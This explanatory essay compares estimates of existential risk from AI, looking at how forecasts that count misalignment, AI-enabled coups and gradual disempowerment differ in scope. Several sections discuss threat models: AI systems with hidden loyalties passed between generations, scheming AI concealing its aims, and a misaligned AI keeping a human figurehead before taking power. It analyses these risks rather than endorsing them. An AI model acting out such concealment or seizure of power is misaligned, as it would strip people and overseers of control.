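The superforecasters gave 1% when they estimated the whole claim directly, against Carlsmith's 5%. Yet they thought alignment would be harder than he did and were more confident that people would build the systems, and the product of their first three probabilities is twice his. The gap comes from later steps, mostly step 5, where he thinks it eight times as likely that a trillion-dollar failure grows into permanent disempowerment.

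Part of the gap comes from step 6, to which Carlsmith gives 95% and the superforecasters 40%. He regards this as largely a question of ethics. The superforecasters may have been more hopeful about what AI systems would do with the future, or set a higher threshold for existential catastrophe. With 95% at that step, the product of their probabilities would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%. So estimates limited to a single cause can still differ because forecasters disagree about which outcomes count as existential catastrophes.

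The usual complaint about a breakdown like this is that multiplying many steps pushes the answer down. People hesitate to give any single step 98%, and they may fail to imagine properly what the world would be like if all the earlier steps had come true. The superforecasters' own answers give this some support, since their direct estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their steps. (Some of that may be an artefact, because the table uses the group's median for each step, and medians do not have to multiply to the median total.)

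*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the related complaint that Carlsmith asks how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The choice matters because multiplying probabilities lowers the estimate for whichever outcome is framed as requiring several things to happen. If a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a probability of 80%, its probability is 33%, but if safety requires five things to go right with the same probabilities, the probability of catastrophe is 67%.

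Carlsmith tried to correct for this. He again got about 5% from a three-step version of the argument and from versions framed in terms of things going well. He admits that this is weak evidence, because by then he was used to thinking in the original six steps. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that leaving a claim whole is also risky, because it hides how many things must be true at once. One forecaster there agreed that splitting up a question is normal practice in forecasting, and useful because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. However, the longest chain this forecaster could remember using had four steps.

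The critics are probably right that the total is somewhat low. This matters less than it otherwise would, because readers who reject one of the probabilities can replace it and recalculate the total.

### Low estimates that cover only misalignment

A blogger's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone, contains both a narrow estimate and a figure for what it leaves out. The reviewer's "p(doom)" is the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. Five things could prevent this, and each probability assumes that the earlier ones have failed:

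- Nobody builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Roughly today's training methods turn out to be enough to avoid catastrophic misalignment (70%).
- More sophisticated methods solve the problem (70%).
- An AI tries something terrible before it is strong enough to succeed, and people shut the technology down (60%).
- The AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

Doom requires all five to fail:

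0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

or 2.6%. The two alignment steps do most of the work. Someone who agreed with everything else but saw no chance that today's methods would be enough would get 8.6%. If more sophisticated methods were hopeless too, the answer would be 29%, and most of the remaining hope would rest on people shutting AI down after a near miss.

The reviewer then gives a second estimate of about 8% for the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. If the two risks do not overlap, they total 10.6%, about four times the stated p(doom). The sum is approximate because the first estimate has no end date.

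The review describes a "reasonable risk" camp at 0.2–10% and a "high-risk" camp at 10–75%, whose members should treat AI doom as by far the leading global priority. The reviewer chooses the first camp because of the 2.6% estimate, but the wider total would fall just inside the second. The estimates are too rough to show which side of 10% anyone is on, but widening the scope can still move someone from well inside the first camp to its edge. Even the wider total leaves out what the reviewer considers the more pressing threat, a future that people survive but that turns out much worse than it could have been.

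Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more optimistic. Their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* puts the risk at 1%, "a tail risk worth considering". Byrnes quotes this estimate in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, first describing it as the risk of human extinction from future AI and later disputing it as the probability that a catastrophic AI takeover ever happens. On Greenblatt's figures, a 1% risk of extinction through takeover would imply a 4% risk of takeover.

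Byrnes points out that most of the essay is about whether AI control has an easy technical solution, which is a narrower question than whether AI will take over. People might have a solution and not use it. Some will want an AI that pursues a goal relentlessly, to win a war or make a lot of money. Others will think it wrong to create only obedient minds, or will want to see what happens. Byrnes therefore expects well-supervised AI to exist alongside power-seeking AI that nobody controls, and he would be pessimistic about takeover even if the technical problem were easy.

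Byrnes also thinks the essay's arguments depend on future AI being trained much like the language models of 2023. He expects the most powerful systems to work quite differently, and says the essay would then not apply to them. So the 1% estimate covers only one cause of catastrophe, and much of the argument for it also assumes one kind of AI.

### Which catastrophes count as misalignment

A narrow estimate needs a rule for which outcomes to count. In his reply to Krueger, Byrnes proposes sorting cases where an AI kills everyone by whether the people who turned it on wanted that to happen. In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger applies the test to any sufficiently bad outcome, including a global dictatorship, and asks what the developers intended.

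Bensinger's rule for mixed cases has a larger effect on the numbers. If someone tries to become dictator using AI but fails to align it, Bensinger classifies the result as an accident, because "it doesn't actually matter what you wanted" if you cannot achieve it. The coup by a company's executives would therefore count as misuse if their secretly loyal military AI did as they wished, but as an accident if it turned on them and took power for itself.

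Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody tries to seize the world with AI, and expects the AI to escape and take over in half of those cases. Following Bensinger's rule, the forecaster would count five percentage points as misalignment and at most five as misuse. A second forecaster with the same expectations who sorted by motive would count all ten as misuse. The two would report different risks from misaligned AI even though they agree on how likely each outcome is.

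This seems the right way to draw the line for an estimate of AI takeover. Once the AI is in charge, the plotters' original aims are a poor guide to what happens next. Better alignment would have prevented the takeover, though the plotters might then have got their dictatorship. Under this rule, a "misalignment" figure can include a lot of risk that starts with people seeking power.

The category of takeover by misaligned AI can include recklessness too. Krueger objects that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and Bensinger and Byrnes answer that people are often to blame for accidents. Carlsmith, who had already met this difficulty, counts power-seeking that designers didn't want as unintended even if they thought it fairly likely and deployed the system anyway, though he concedes that this "isn't particularly principled". His 5% estimate therefore includes cases where companies knew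 the danger as well as cases where they were taken by surprise.

Other cases are harder to classify by this test. Byrnes mentions a few people who want AI to be as capable and independent as possible even if humanity goes extinct, because they see it as the next stage of evolution. They accept extinction without exactly seeking it. He also describes a war in which both sides use AI and the fighting wipes out humanity. Each side's generals wanted to win, and their systems tried to do what they asked. Byrnes accepts that this is neither an accident nor misuse, and agrees with Krueger that the two words do not cover every case. He defends only the distinction between what designers intended and what they never wanted. Krueger doubts even that distinction, since nobody designed those systems to end humanity. Byrnes regards such cases as marginal, and his main concern, a power-seeking AI that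 kills everyone, is clearly unintended.

### When people read the narrow number as the total

Counting only takeover is most misleading when someone takes the result for the whole risk from AI. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks that many people already dismiss existential risk from AI altogether because they find it implausible that a superintelligence would go rogue. He considers this a mistake because, in his view, the fundamental danger is that such systems would confer great power and make dangerous technologies much easier to create, even if they always obeyed.

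By the reviewer's figures, a conclusive argument that AI will never be misaligned would remove 2.6 percentage points of risk and leave the other 8%, or more if some of the takeovers it ruled out would have prevented other disasters. Someone who had heard only the p(doom) would think the problem was solved, though at least three-quarters of the risk would remain.

People who prefer the narrow scope can reply that a combined number hides the step that people dispute. Two forecasters might both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, with one assigning 9 percentage points to misaligned AI and 1 to everything else, and the other doing the reverse. They would appear to agree, but a breakthrough in alignment should delight the first, while the second might worry about who gets to use it. If the first forecaster became convinced that alignment was easy, their total would fall sharply, and anyone who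 had seen only the 10% would not know why.

The reply justifies estimating takeover separately, but not calling that estimate P(doom), because people may then mistake it for the total. The reviewer reduced this risk by stating what the 2.6% covers and giving the 8% in the next sentence, but still used P(doom), the term people repeat, only for the smaller number.

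## Counting misuse and human power grabs

The reviewer's 8% covers catastrophes that people bring about with AI. The case for adding them to the total is that humanity loses its future if an engineered virus kills everyone or one dictator rules the world permanently, whoever or whatever caused it. Someone deciding how much AI risk is worth taking needs to know the chance of that loss from every cause.

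War, terrorism and coups existed before AI, so a fair total should perhaps include only the risk that AI adds. Calculating that requires one estimate with AI and one without, and forecasters seldom give both. A single figure like 8% can also combine dangers that have little in common. A mass-casualty attack requires a few people who want to kill enormous numbers of others, but governments can go to war without wanting that. A seizure of power requires people who want to rule, and they are much more common than people who want mass deaths.

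### Attacks and wars

Tom Davidson, who studies power grabs at the research organisation Forethought, considers coups a more important risk than AI-assisted terrorism, though he said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*) that he had not thought about the comparison in depth. He thinks killing everyone with a bioweapon would be quite hard, especially if defenders have AI too. Hardly anyone wants to do it, and nearly everybody with power has a reason to keep dangerous systems away from those who do. But many people want more power, and some of them will be running the companies and governments that control the strongest AI.

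A team that entered Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI was more worried about pandemics, and argued that attackers have a large advantage over defenders. They also thought a disease that killed 95% of people could end civilisation for good, because the survivors would have no fossil fuels they could extract without heavy machinery. If so, an attack could be an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. This is speculative, but a forecaster who accepts it should give a much higher probability of catastrophe than one who counts only extinction.

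In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Martin ranks war as the biggest threat, rating it high for severity and moderate for plausibility. New technologies have often proved destructive through war, and AI could make war worse in fairly clear ways. It could speed up weapons research, or convince rival states that whoever leads in AI will dominate the rest. Automated command systems could also misjudge an attack and escalate before anyone intervened. Martin describes the ratings as first impressions, not rigorous analysis.

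Martin uses "misuse" for any catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions, which is much broader than deliberate harm. The category includes "decay", such as the collapse of automated infrastructure, which most other authors would call structural. Terrorism with AI-designed weapons also comes under decay, because Martin sorts cases by how the world ends up. Adding an estimate for structural risk to a probability for "misuse" in this sense would count some scenarios twice.

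### Three ways AI could help a coup

A coup normally needs many people to go along with it. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they side with whoever they think will win. Plotters backed by only a small part of the army can therefore succeed by capturing a radio station and announcing that the army supports them, provided nobody contradicts them. They still need the rest of society to cooperate afterwards. Davidson told AXRP of a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because discontent had become so widespread.

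*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence on other people. The paper considers systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Such systems would create three new risk factors.

The first is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with systems that follow the leader's orders, even illegal ones. Soldiers in the United States are loyal to the constitution, but its drafters did not anticipate robot armies, and a president could claim that military AI should simply obey the commander-in-chief. Rivalry with another country might lead the government to rush the decision.

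AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the law or the public while advancing the interests of one person. The leaders of an AI company are best placed to arrange this, particularly if AI has already replaced most of their researchers. One generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next, until it reached the systems that run the army. Davidson thinks this would be technically harder for company leaders than for a head of state, because someone might discover the loyalty years later. The army would also use many different systems and have its own experts check them.

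The third risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Davidson and colleagues use a rough calculation to show how much labour this could put in a few hands. By 2030 the largest AI company may have computers that perform about 10²³ operations per second, and estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between

10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁶ and 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10¹⁰

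copies, or 1 million to 10 billion. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson imagined a leader who secretly diverts 1% of a company's computing power and gets the equivalent of a million capable people working on how to seize power.

The three can reinforce one another. For example, a president with exclusive access might use it to find the best political strategy for getting loyal systems into the army. Once those systems were in place, the president would no longer need superior advice.

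### How little differs from AI takeover

Davidson's basic threat model for a coup closely follows the one for AI takeover.

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers build superhuman AI | Developers build superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

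A forecaster who accepts step 1 and believes that superhuman AI could defeat a modern state has already accepted most of what a coup requires. The remaining question is who or what directs the AI. Anyone who considers AI takeover a serious risk but dismisses coups therefore needs a reason to think step 2 is much less likely for people than for machines.

Davidson expects hidden loyalties to become technically possible before "scheming", in which an AI conceals aims that nobody meant it to have, because a company could put a large research effort into a hidden loyalty, while scheming would have to arise by accident. A politician can also win an election and then dismantle the checks on their power. An AI cannot legally become president, so it could use this route only as a stepping stone. Misaligned systems, however, may find allies more easily than human plotters. If one company's training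 methods produce misaligned AI, its competitors' methods probably do too, and the systems might cooperate. One chief executive's secret plot is much weaker evidence that other executives are plotting.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that company leaders might hold back from a power grab because an AI built to hide its loyalty to them might also be hiding aims of its own. He thought even a 5% chance of handing the world to a hostile AI might deter someone whose life is already comfortable. Davidson replied that the leaders might trust their own tests, and that if they were going to deploy the system widely anyway, the plot would add little to the danger. He conceded that plotters would probably want to get their AI into the army faster than they otherwise would, and that fear of misalignment could stop them.

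Filan's argument is most reassuring when people know that alignment is unsolved. If everyone wrongly believes it is solved, Davidson and colleagues think plotters might use a misaligned AI and succeed for a while, until the AI took power itself.

### A human ruler who is not in charge

Finnveden, a co-author, describes a version of this that is hard to classify. After a coup, the AI systems are almost certain to end up in control eventually. For now they keep a human leader in place because this is convenient in international politics, and the leader believes the power is real. Under Bensinger's rule for plotters who fail to align their AI, this counts as an AI takeover, but someone who recorded who governed the country a year after the coup would call it a human takeover.

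The choice also affects the question of whether a completed human takeover makes a later AI takeover less likely. Finnveden thinks it does, for two reasons. First, the new ruler has ended the race to build AI within the country, and may be able to end the international race too if the country has a big lead. Second, the coup is evidence of alignment, because the AI was capable of taking over a country and handed power to the person who gave the orders.

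Other participants in the discussion doubted both reasons. Reckless competition between countries might continue, and a human leader who was useful to a misaligned AI during the coup might still be useful to it afterwards. They also thought that a world careless enough to allow a coup would probably have neglected alignment, because some of the same precautions help prevent both coups and misalignment. Finnveden accepted that the first reason fails if the international race is very close. The second depends on how people classify a leader who is only a figurehead.

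In a hypothetical set of 100 successful coups, the AI is truly loyal in 60 and misaligned in 40. The misaligned AI takes power at once in 20 cases, and in the other 20 it waits behind a human leader and takes over later. If the waiting cases count as AI takeover, there are 60 human takeovers, none of which leads to AI takeover later. If they count as human takeover, there are 80, and a quarter of them end with AI in charge. AI ends up in charge 40 times under either definition, as Finnveden's argument implies. But a forecaster who used the second definition and added the 80 human takeovers to the 40 cases that end with AI in charge would count the 20 waiting cases twice and get a total of 120.

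Whether preventing coups is worthwhile also depends on how the two risks interact. One commenter supposed that a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and would prevent one. A coup would then replace a chance of losing everything with a certain loss of a tenth, which is a smaller expected loss for anyone who puts the probability of AI takeover above 10%.

Finnveden replied that human takeovers would mostly replace futures in which nobody takes over. The leader of an AI-enabled coup has to trust the AI, and can't easily use people to supervise it because most of them oppose the plan. That gives a misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to take power itself. If it hands power to the leader anyway, alignment was probably going well, and AI takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup.

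Finnveden's argument seems the stronger one. He argues that a completed human takeover is largely a sign that the risk of AI takeover was already low. Preventing coups would then reduce the total risk by nearly the whole probability of a coup, because an AI takeover would follow in few of the cases where a coup was prevented. He still advises people who consider a human takeover far less bad than an AI takeover to check that their measures against coups do not make AI takeover more likely.

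### Probabilities for a coup

Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at about 10% in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), a podcast interview from July. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson* includes a transcript. He told the host, "I would guess it's 10% or something," and was thinking of the United States. He said existing political trends without AI would give around 2%, so by his figures AI adds about eight percentage points. He gave no number for the next five years but would not rule out a coup in that time, because AI might automate AI research within three years and a few people might control superintelligence a year later.

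The following month he gave AXRP a figure of 10% again for the United States, this time without specifying a time period, and called the number "very made up". He reasoned that somebody powerful would have to decide to do something egregious, and the attempt would have to work. He gave each step 40%, which multiplies to 16%, and treated the result as roughly 10%. He also wondered whether the total should be higher, since company leaders and heads of state offer separate routes to a coup. In the earlier interview with 80,000 Hours he had declined to give a percentage, saying only that he was not confident the chance was below 1%.

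The length of the period may matter less than usual for this estimate. Davidson expects the danger to peak while AI is taking over work in government and the army, and then to pass. If the AI systems refuse to help anyone seize power, a country could become far more resistant to coups than any democracy is today. On that view, extending the period from 30 years to 100 should add fairly little to the estimate, unless the transition comes late.

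Davidson's rough probability for AI takeover is also 10%, and he ranks coups as perhaps the second most important AI risk, after takeover. He thinks extra effort on coups would be worth more because so few people work on them. This is a judgement about priorities, as are the funding preferences of leaders in the field. The matching probabilities do not make the two risks equal, because a coup in one country is not yet an existential catastrophe. If half of such coups led to permanent control of the world, the 10% would add at most five percentage points to a total for existential risk, and less if the takeover estimate already includes some of the same futures. Coups in other countries could add to the total. Davidson thinks countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, are at very large risk of a leader using AI to take complete control.

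The entrants in the 2023 essay contest tried to estimate the risk of all AI catastrophes together, whether or not they involved loss of control. They assumed that AGI exists by 2070, which they considered more than 65% likely.

| Outcome, if AGI exists by 2070 | With loss of control | Without loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable catastrophe | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
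| Any catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

Some sums differ slightly because of rounding. The 26% came from combining forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus with a model of when AGI will arrive. The entrants then sorted the catastrophes into 16 scenarios by how intense competition was, how fast AI improved, whether one system dominated, and whether it was aligned. For each scenario, they judged how often people would lose control of the AI and how often the world would recover.

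In these figures, catastrophes without loss of control are nearly twice as common as those with it, but only about 36% of them are permanent, compared with 63% for loss of control. An estimate that covered only loss of control would therefore leave out about half of the existential risk and almost two-thirds of all catastrophes. Multiplying the 6.0% by a 65% chance of AGI gives about 4%. The reviewer gave 8% for a similar but not identical set of dangers.

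The breakdown is useful mainly for showing where judgements enter, and most of the inputs are the entrants' own guesses. One reader objected that the entrants had ignored cyberattacks and that ordinary biosecurity should also work against AI-designed pandemics. The entrants defended their view of pandemics but admitted they hadn't considered cyberattacks, and said they should have consulted at least a few researchers instead of relying so much on published work.

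### Whether a tyranny would be permanent

Counting a coup as an existential catastrophe means assuming that nobody will ever overthrow the new regime. Martin rates the plausibility of lasting worldwide totalitarianism as low because totalitarian states have been rare. Martin thinks a modest increase in authoritarianism is more likely, but calls it "sub-existential". The historical record supports this. More than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, and none gave anyone permanent power over the world. Even dictators have had to share some power with the people who could remove them.

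Davidson and colleagues reply that AI could take away the means people have used to remove dictators. A general strike achieves little if machines do the work, and a robot army might not refuse to fire on a crowd. The ruler could replace even close allies with AI. The regime might also survive the ruler's death, because AI systems could keep pursuing the ruler's goals far into the future. This is a convincing answer to the hope of revolt from within if AI can do all the work.

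Other countries are a bigger obstacle. Davidson and colleagues accept that outsiders could prevent permanent rule if the coup leaders controlled only one state, though governments might also sign permanent treaties not to interfere. Davidson does not expect much from foreign intervention. He told 80,000 Hours that other countries seldom manage to restore democracy after a coup, even in weak states, and the United States has nuclear weapons.

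The leaders of a coup in the United States might also gain control of the rest of the world. Davidson cites an analysis by the researcher Carl Shulman, in which the British Empire's share of world output grew from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, helped by its lead in the Industrial Revolution. The ratio of its output to the rest of the world's rose from 1:99 to 8:92, or about 8.6-fold. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output, a ratio of 1:3. The same relative growth would bring it to about 2.9:1, or 74% of the total. Economic dominance would make effective resistance from abroad much harder, although it is not the same as political control and Britain's eventually ended.

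"Permanent" is a demanding standard, however. Suppose a regime has a 2% chance of falling each year. Its chance of lasting a century is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If AI cut that annual chance a hundredfold, to 0.02%, the regime would have a 98% chance of lasting a century but still only about a 13% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Even 10,000 years might be too short to meet Greaves's test. Davidson and colleagues' reply therefore holds only if the chance of overthrow falls almost to zero or the regime does irreversible damage before it ends.

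A permanent ruler might also leave much of humanity's potential intact, in which case the takeover might not count as an existential catastrophe. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that people in the field have usually assumed a human ruler could still build a great future, while a misaligned AI would create nothing of value. He sees some reasons to think human takeover could be worse. He would prefer ten rulers to one, because they would have to compromise, and a ruler who let many ideologies flourish to one who imposed a single vision.

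## Counting gradual and structural loss of human control

An AI takeover or a coup requires a person or an AI that seeks power, but humanity could also lose control of its future without anyone trying to take it. Companies, voters and governments might each make choices that suit them but together produce a result that none of them wanted. An estimate that covers only takeover and deliberate harm leaves these cases out.

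### Reckless deployment

Krueger's 2023 post criticizes the division of AI catastrophes into accidents and misuse. Krueger believes that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, and compares it to climate change. People burn fuel for their own benefit, not to heat the planet, and everyone shares the damage. Krueger expects AI developers to behave in the same way unless regulation stops them, because they get the benefits of deploying a risky system while the rest of the world bears most of the risk. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little extra risk of extinction for a large personal gain.

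"Misuse" is a poor word for this kind of loss of control because it suggests that someone malicious got what they wanted. Krueger objects that "accident" makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable. Rohin Shah, first author of the Google DeepMind scheme, replied that "structural" suggests more strongly than "accident" that nobody in particular did wrong, since people who call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents still blame Boeing. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

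*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) makes a more recent version of the argument, using the same crashes. It compares AI companies with the organisations behind the 737 MAX, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* and the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and argues that AI developers face the same pressures to drift towards failure, however capable their systems become. The cases show how such a drift can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often it ends in disaster, since all three were chosen because it did.

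Krueger also notes that structural risk can involve AI that is out of control, so a structural estimate may overlap heavily with a misalignment estimate. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might put the risk of existential catastrophe at 20%, made up of 15 percentage points for AI takeover, 2 for coups and 3 for a gradual loss of control. Suppose 12 of the 15 takeover points come from scenarios in which developers release a dangerous system because they are racing a competitor. If everything with a structural cause counts as structural risk, those 12 points and the 3 for gradual loss of control make up 75% of the total. The 15 takeover points count as misalignment and also make up 75%, so the forecaster can consistently say that most of the risk is structural and that most of it comes from misaligned AI.

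Shah and colleagues define structural risk more narrowly, excluding any harm that better alignment or better safety controls on a single system would have prevented. If such measures would have stopped every takeover, only the 3 points for gradual loss of control still count as structural, and the structural share falls to 15%.

### How people could lose control without a takeover

Those last 3 points represent *gradual disempowerment*, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without anyone seizing power. Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues introduced the idea in a 2025 paper of that name. They make four main claims.

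The first is that institutions serve people partly because they need people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He attributed democracy to competition between countries rather than moral enlightenment, arguing that countries where ordinary people had schooling and a say in government fought better and produced more than their rivals.

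The second claim is that AI removes this need once it can do everything people do at a lower cost. People would lose their wages and then their part in economic decisions. Duvenaud expects politicians to rely on AI advisers until they do little more than pass on the advice. This reliance may well improve government at first. Perhaps 30% or 40% of people would have a huge amount of free time, and many would use it to demand a larger share of what AI produces. He thinks a state that allowed them to protest as freely as people can today might collapse. The state would also have less reason to let people move freely, because nobody would have to get to work.

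AI's effect on culture is less obvious. Until now, successful cultures have had to keep people alive and productive, because a group whose beliefs stopped its members from working or feeding themselves would have lost out to its neighbours. Tom Davidson, who criticises much of the argument, calls this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI does the work, beliefs that are bad for people can spread without ruining the society that holds them.

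Third, the three declines reinforce one another. If films and songs persuade voters that AI deserves property rights, for example, AI systems may come to own wealth, some of which will pay for more such films and songs. One of the paper's co-authors told Davidson that such a loop could easily work against people. Davidson replied that the paper had not made clear to him why the three systems, which all start out serving people, would not instead help one another continue to do so. This looks like a gap in the argument, because a feedback loop can strengthen a decline but something else has to start it. Davidson suggested that ordinary economic competition could start the decline, because it rewards whoever hands decisions to AI first.

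The last claim is that the loss may be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of getting it back. They might still be numerous and prosperous. A country that let AI govern it for fifty years would not qualify if its voters could still take back control.

Kulveit and colleagues think permanent disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, because human life uses a lot of resources. Duvenaud imagines a long period in which people live in luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. Eventually land or energy becomes scarce, and the rest of society starts to see it as criminally decadent for a family or commune of 10 to 100 people to live on an acre that could support millions of virtual beings. He admits he has no conclusive argument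 against the happier possibility that humans keep a small income from the machine economy forever.

The people in those apartments show why estimates of "disempowerment" can differ. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three mechanisms that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguished in 2024. AI systems may exercise power over people (domination), undermine their ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). The apartment dwellers have suffered only disenfranchisement. Someone who counts that as an existential catastrophe will date the catastrophe long before anyone goes hungry, while someone who requires incapacitation may never count it.

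The process might begin before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that human workers will first compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster or more capable, but their work reflects human values less well, important economic and cultural work will drift away from what people value. The study offers this as a possible link to gradual disempowerment, but present-day usage patterns cannot show how far the drift would go.

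### Duvenaud's 70–80%

Wiblin asked Duvenaud to divide his probability of doom between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave only a total, 70–80% by 2100. By "doom" he meant a world in which "almost everything that I value has been destroyed". He said people might not be literally dead but might exist only as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. The written summary of the interview replaces "almost everything that I value" with "much of what humanity values", which is a lower threshold.

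The total is high mainly because Duvenaud thinks competition will force humans, like every animal in history, to evolve into something unrecognisable or die. He thinks their successors will probably care about little except growth. He allows a small chance that competition will produce amazing beings with wonderful lives, but he almost counts that as doom too if he, his family and most other people die along the way.

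Wiblin then asked what Duvenaud's P(doom) would be if he counted a dynamic future full of intelligent beings as good, even if he did not find what they did beautiful. Duvenaud said 5% or 10%, which is the chance that a single stable power takes over and mostly gets its values wrong. So even if his predictions stay the same, between 60 and 75 percentage points of his P(doom) depend on how he values one kind of future.

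None of this gives the probability of human extinction. The 70–80% is an upper bound on it if Duvenaud always counts extinction as doom. He could believe that extinction by 2100 is 10% likely and that in another 65% of futures people survive without anything he cares about. He would then agree with a forecaster who gave "10%" and meant extinction. The lower figure of 5–10% doesn't estimate extinction either, because it counts as a success a world where thriving machines have replaced humans.

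Duvenaud's 70–80% includes outcomes other than gradual disempowerment. He told Wiblin that the most likely future is one in which humanity goes some way towards gradual disempowerment and then fails at alignment, or suffers a much faster takeover. He did not say how much those endings contribute to the total.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, gives a reason why the order matters. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he treats gradual disempowerment as what happens if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, even if developers succeed in aligning AI to its users, and he doubts that humans would survive it for long. For illustration, someone with this view might put AI takeover at 40% and gradual disempowerment at 90% in the worlds that escape takeover. The total is

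0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94

or 94%. If a breakthrough in alignment removed the whole risk of takeover, the total would only fall to 90%. On such a view, a low estimate of misalignment risk is hardly reassuring.

### Davidson and Kulveit on misalignment

Davidson, who has also worked on AI-enabled coups, doubts that gradual disempowerment adds much to the total. In 2025 notes on the paper, which he described as very rough, he wrote that he had not heard of any version that leaves every human powerless without misalignment and is about as plausible as a coup or a takeover by power-seeking AI. He thought the convincing versions either rely on misalignment or end with power concentrated among a few humans. He guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though developers have solved alignment are a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.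 He puts the probability of AI takeover at roughly 10%, so a tenth of that would be about 1%.

Kulveit replied that this depends on what "aligned" means. In a fairly common sense, an AI is aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment can happen with AI like that, and without a few humans ending up in power. He would accept Davidson's claim only if "aligned" meant something far more demanding, such as "solves AI safety" or carrying out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. An AI that met either standard would be unlikely to help create a world that people would hate, so on those definitions gradual disempowerment almost automatically requires misalignment.

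Davidson called this a useful clarification but still disagreed. With AI that was aligned in the ordinary sense, he was much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. Another participant found the comparison odd, because AI that well aligned would not be much of a power-seeking danger either. Davidson agreed and said he had meant that if gradual disempowerment is a worry only in worlds with such AI, it worries him much less overall than power-seeking AI does.

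So the two had been using one word for different things, and clearing this up did not bring their estimates together. A second difference was also partly about wording. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that a risk does not have to be as plausible as a coup to deserve attention, and Davidson changed his summary to state his claim more precisely.

The choice of label affects the numbers more. Davidson accepts that the process could disempower most people while those who own capital or control AI stay in charge, even if none of them set out to seize power. He counts this as power concentration. A forecaster who gave 10% to that outcome and 1% to the disempowerment of everybody could report an 11% risk of gradual disempowerment if the category depends on the process, or 1% if it depends on the final distribution of power.

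The remaining disagreement is about whether the people who formally own and govern things would keep real control. Davidson argues that although people would no longer earn wages, some would own the machines, and AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied workers might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. Kulveit answered that both property and taxation rely on the state, so people would depend on it more than they do now. Davidson asked why, given that all income already depends on the state. Someone replied on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. That is a good answer for ordinary people, but it does less to explain how the richest owners, who have influence over the state, would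 lose out.

Davidson argued that people with money decide what culture sells. Kulveit thought this was too much like economics, which treats consumers' preferences as already formed, when culture largely creates them. His example was Elon Musk, whose opinions are influenced by anonymous social media accounts that people in India and Pakistan run for a little income, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson observed that humans would own the AI systems that produced culture, and that ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his influence.

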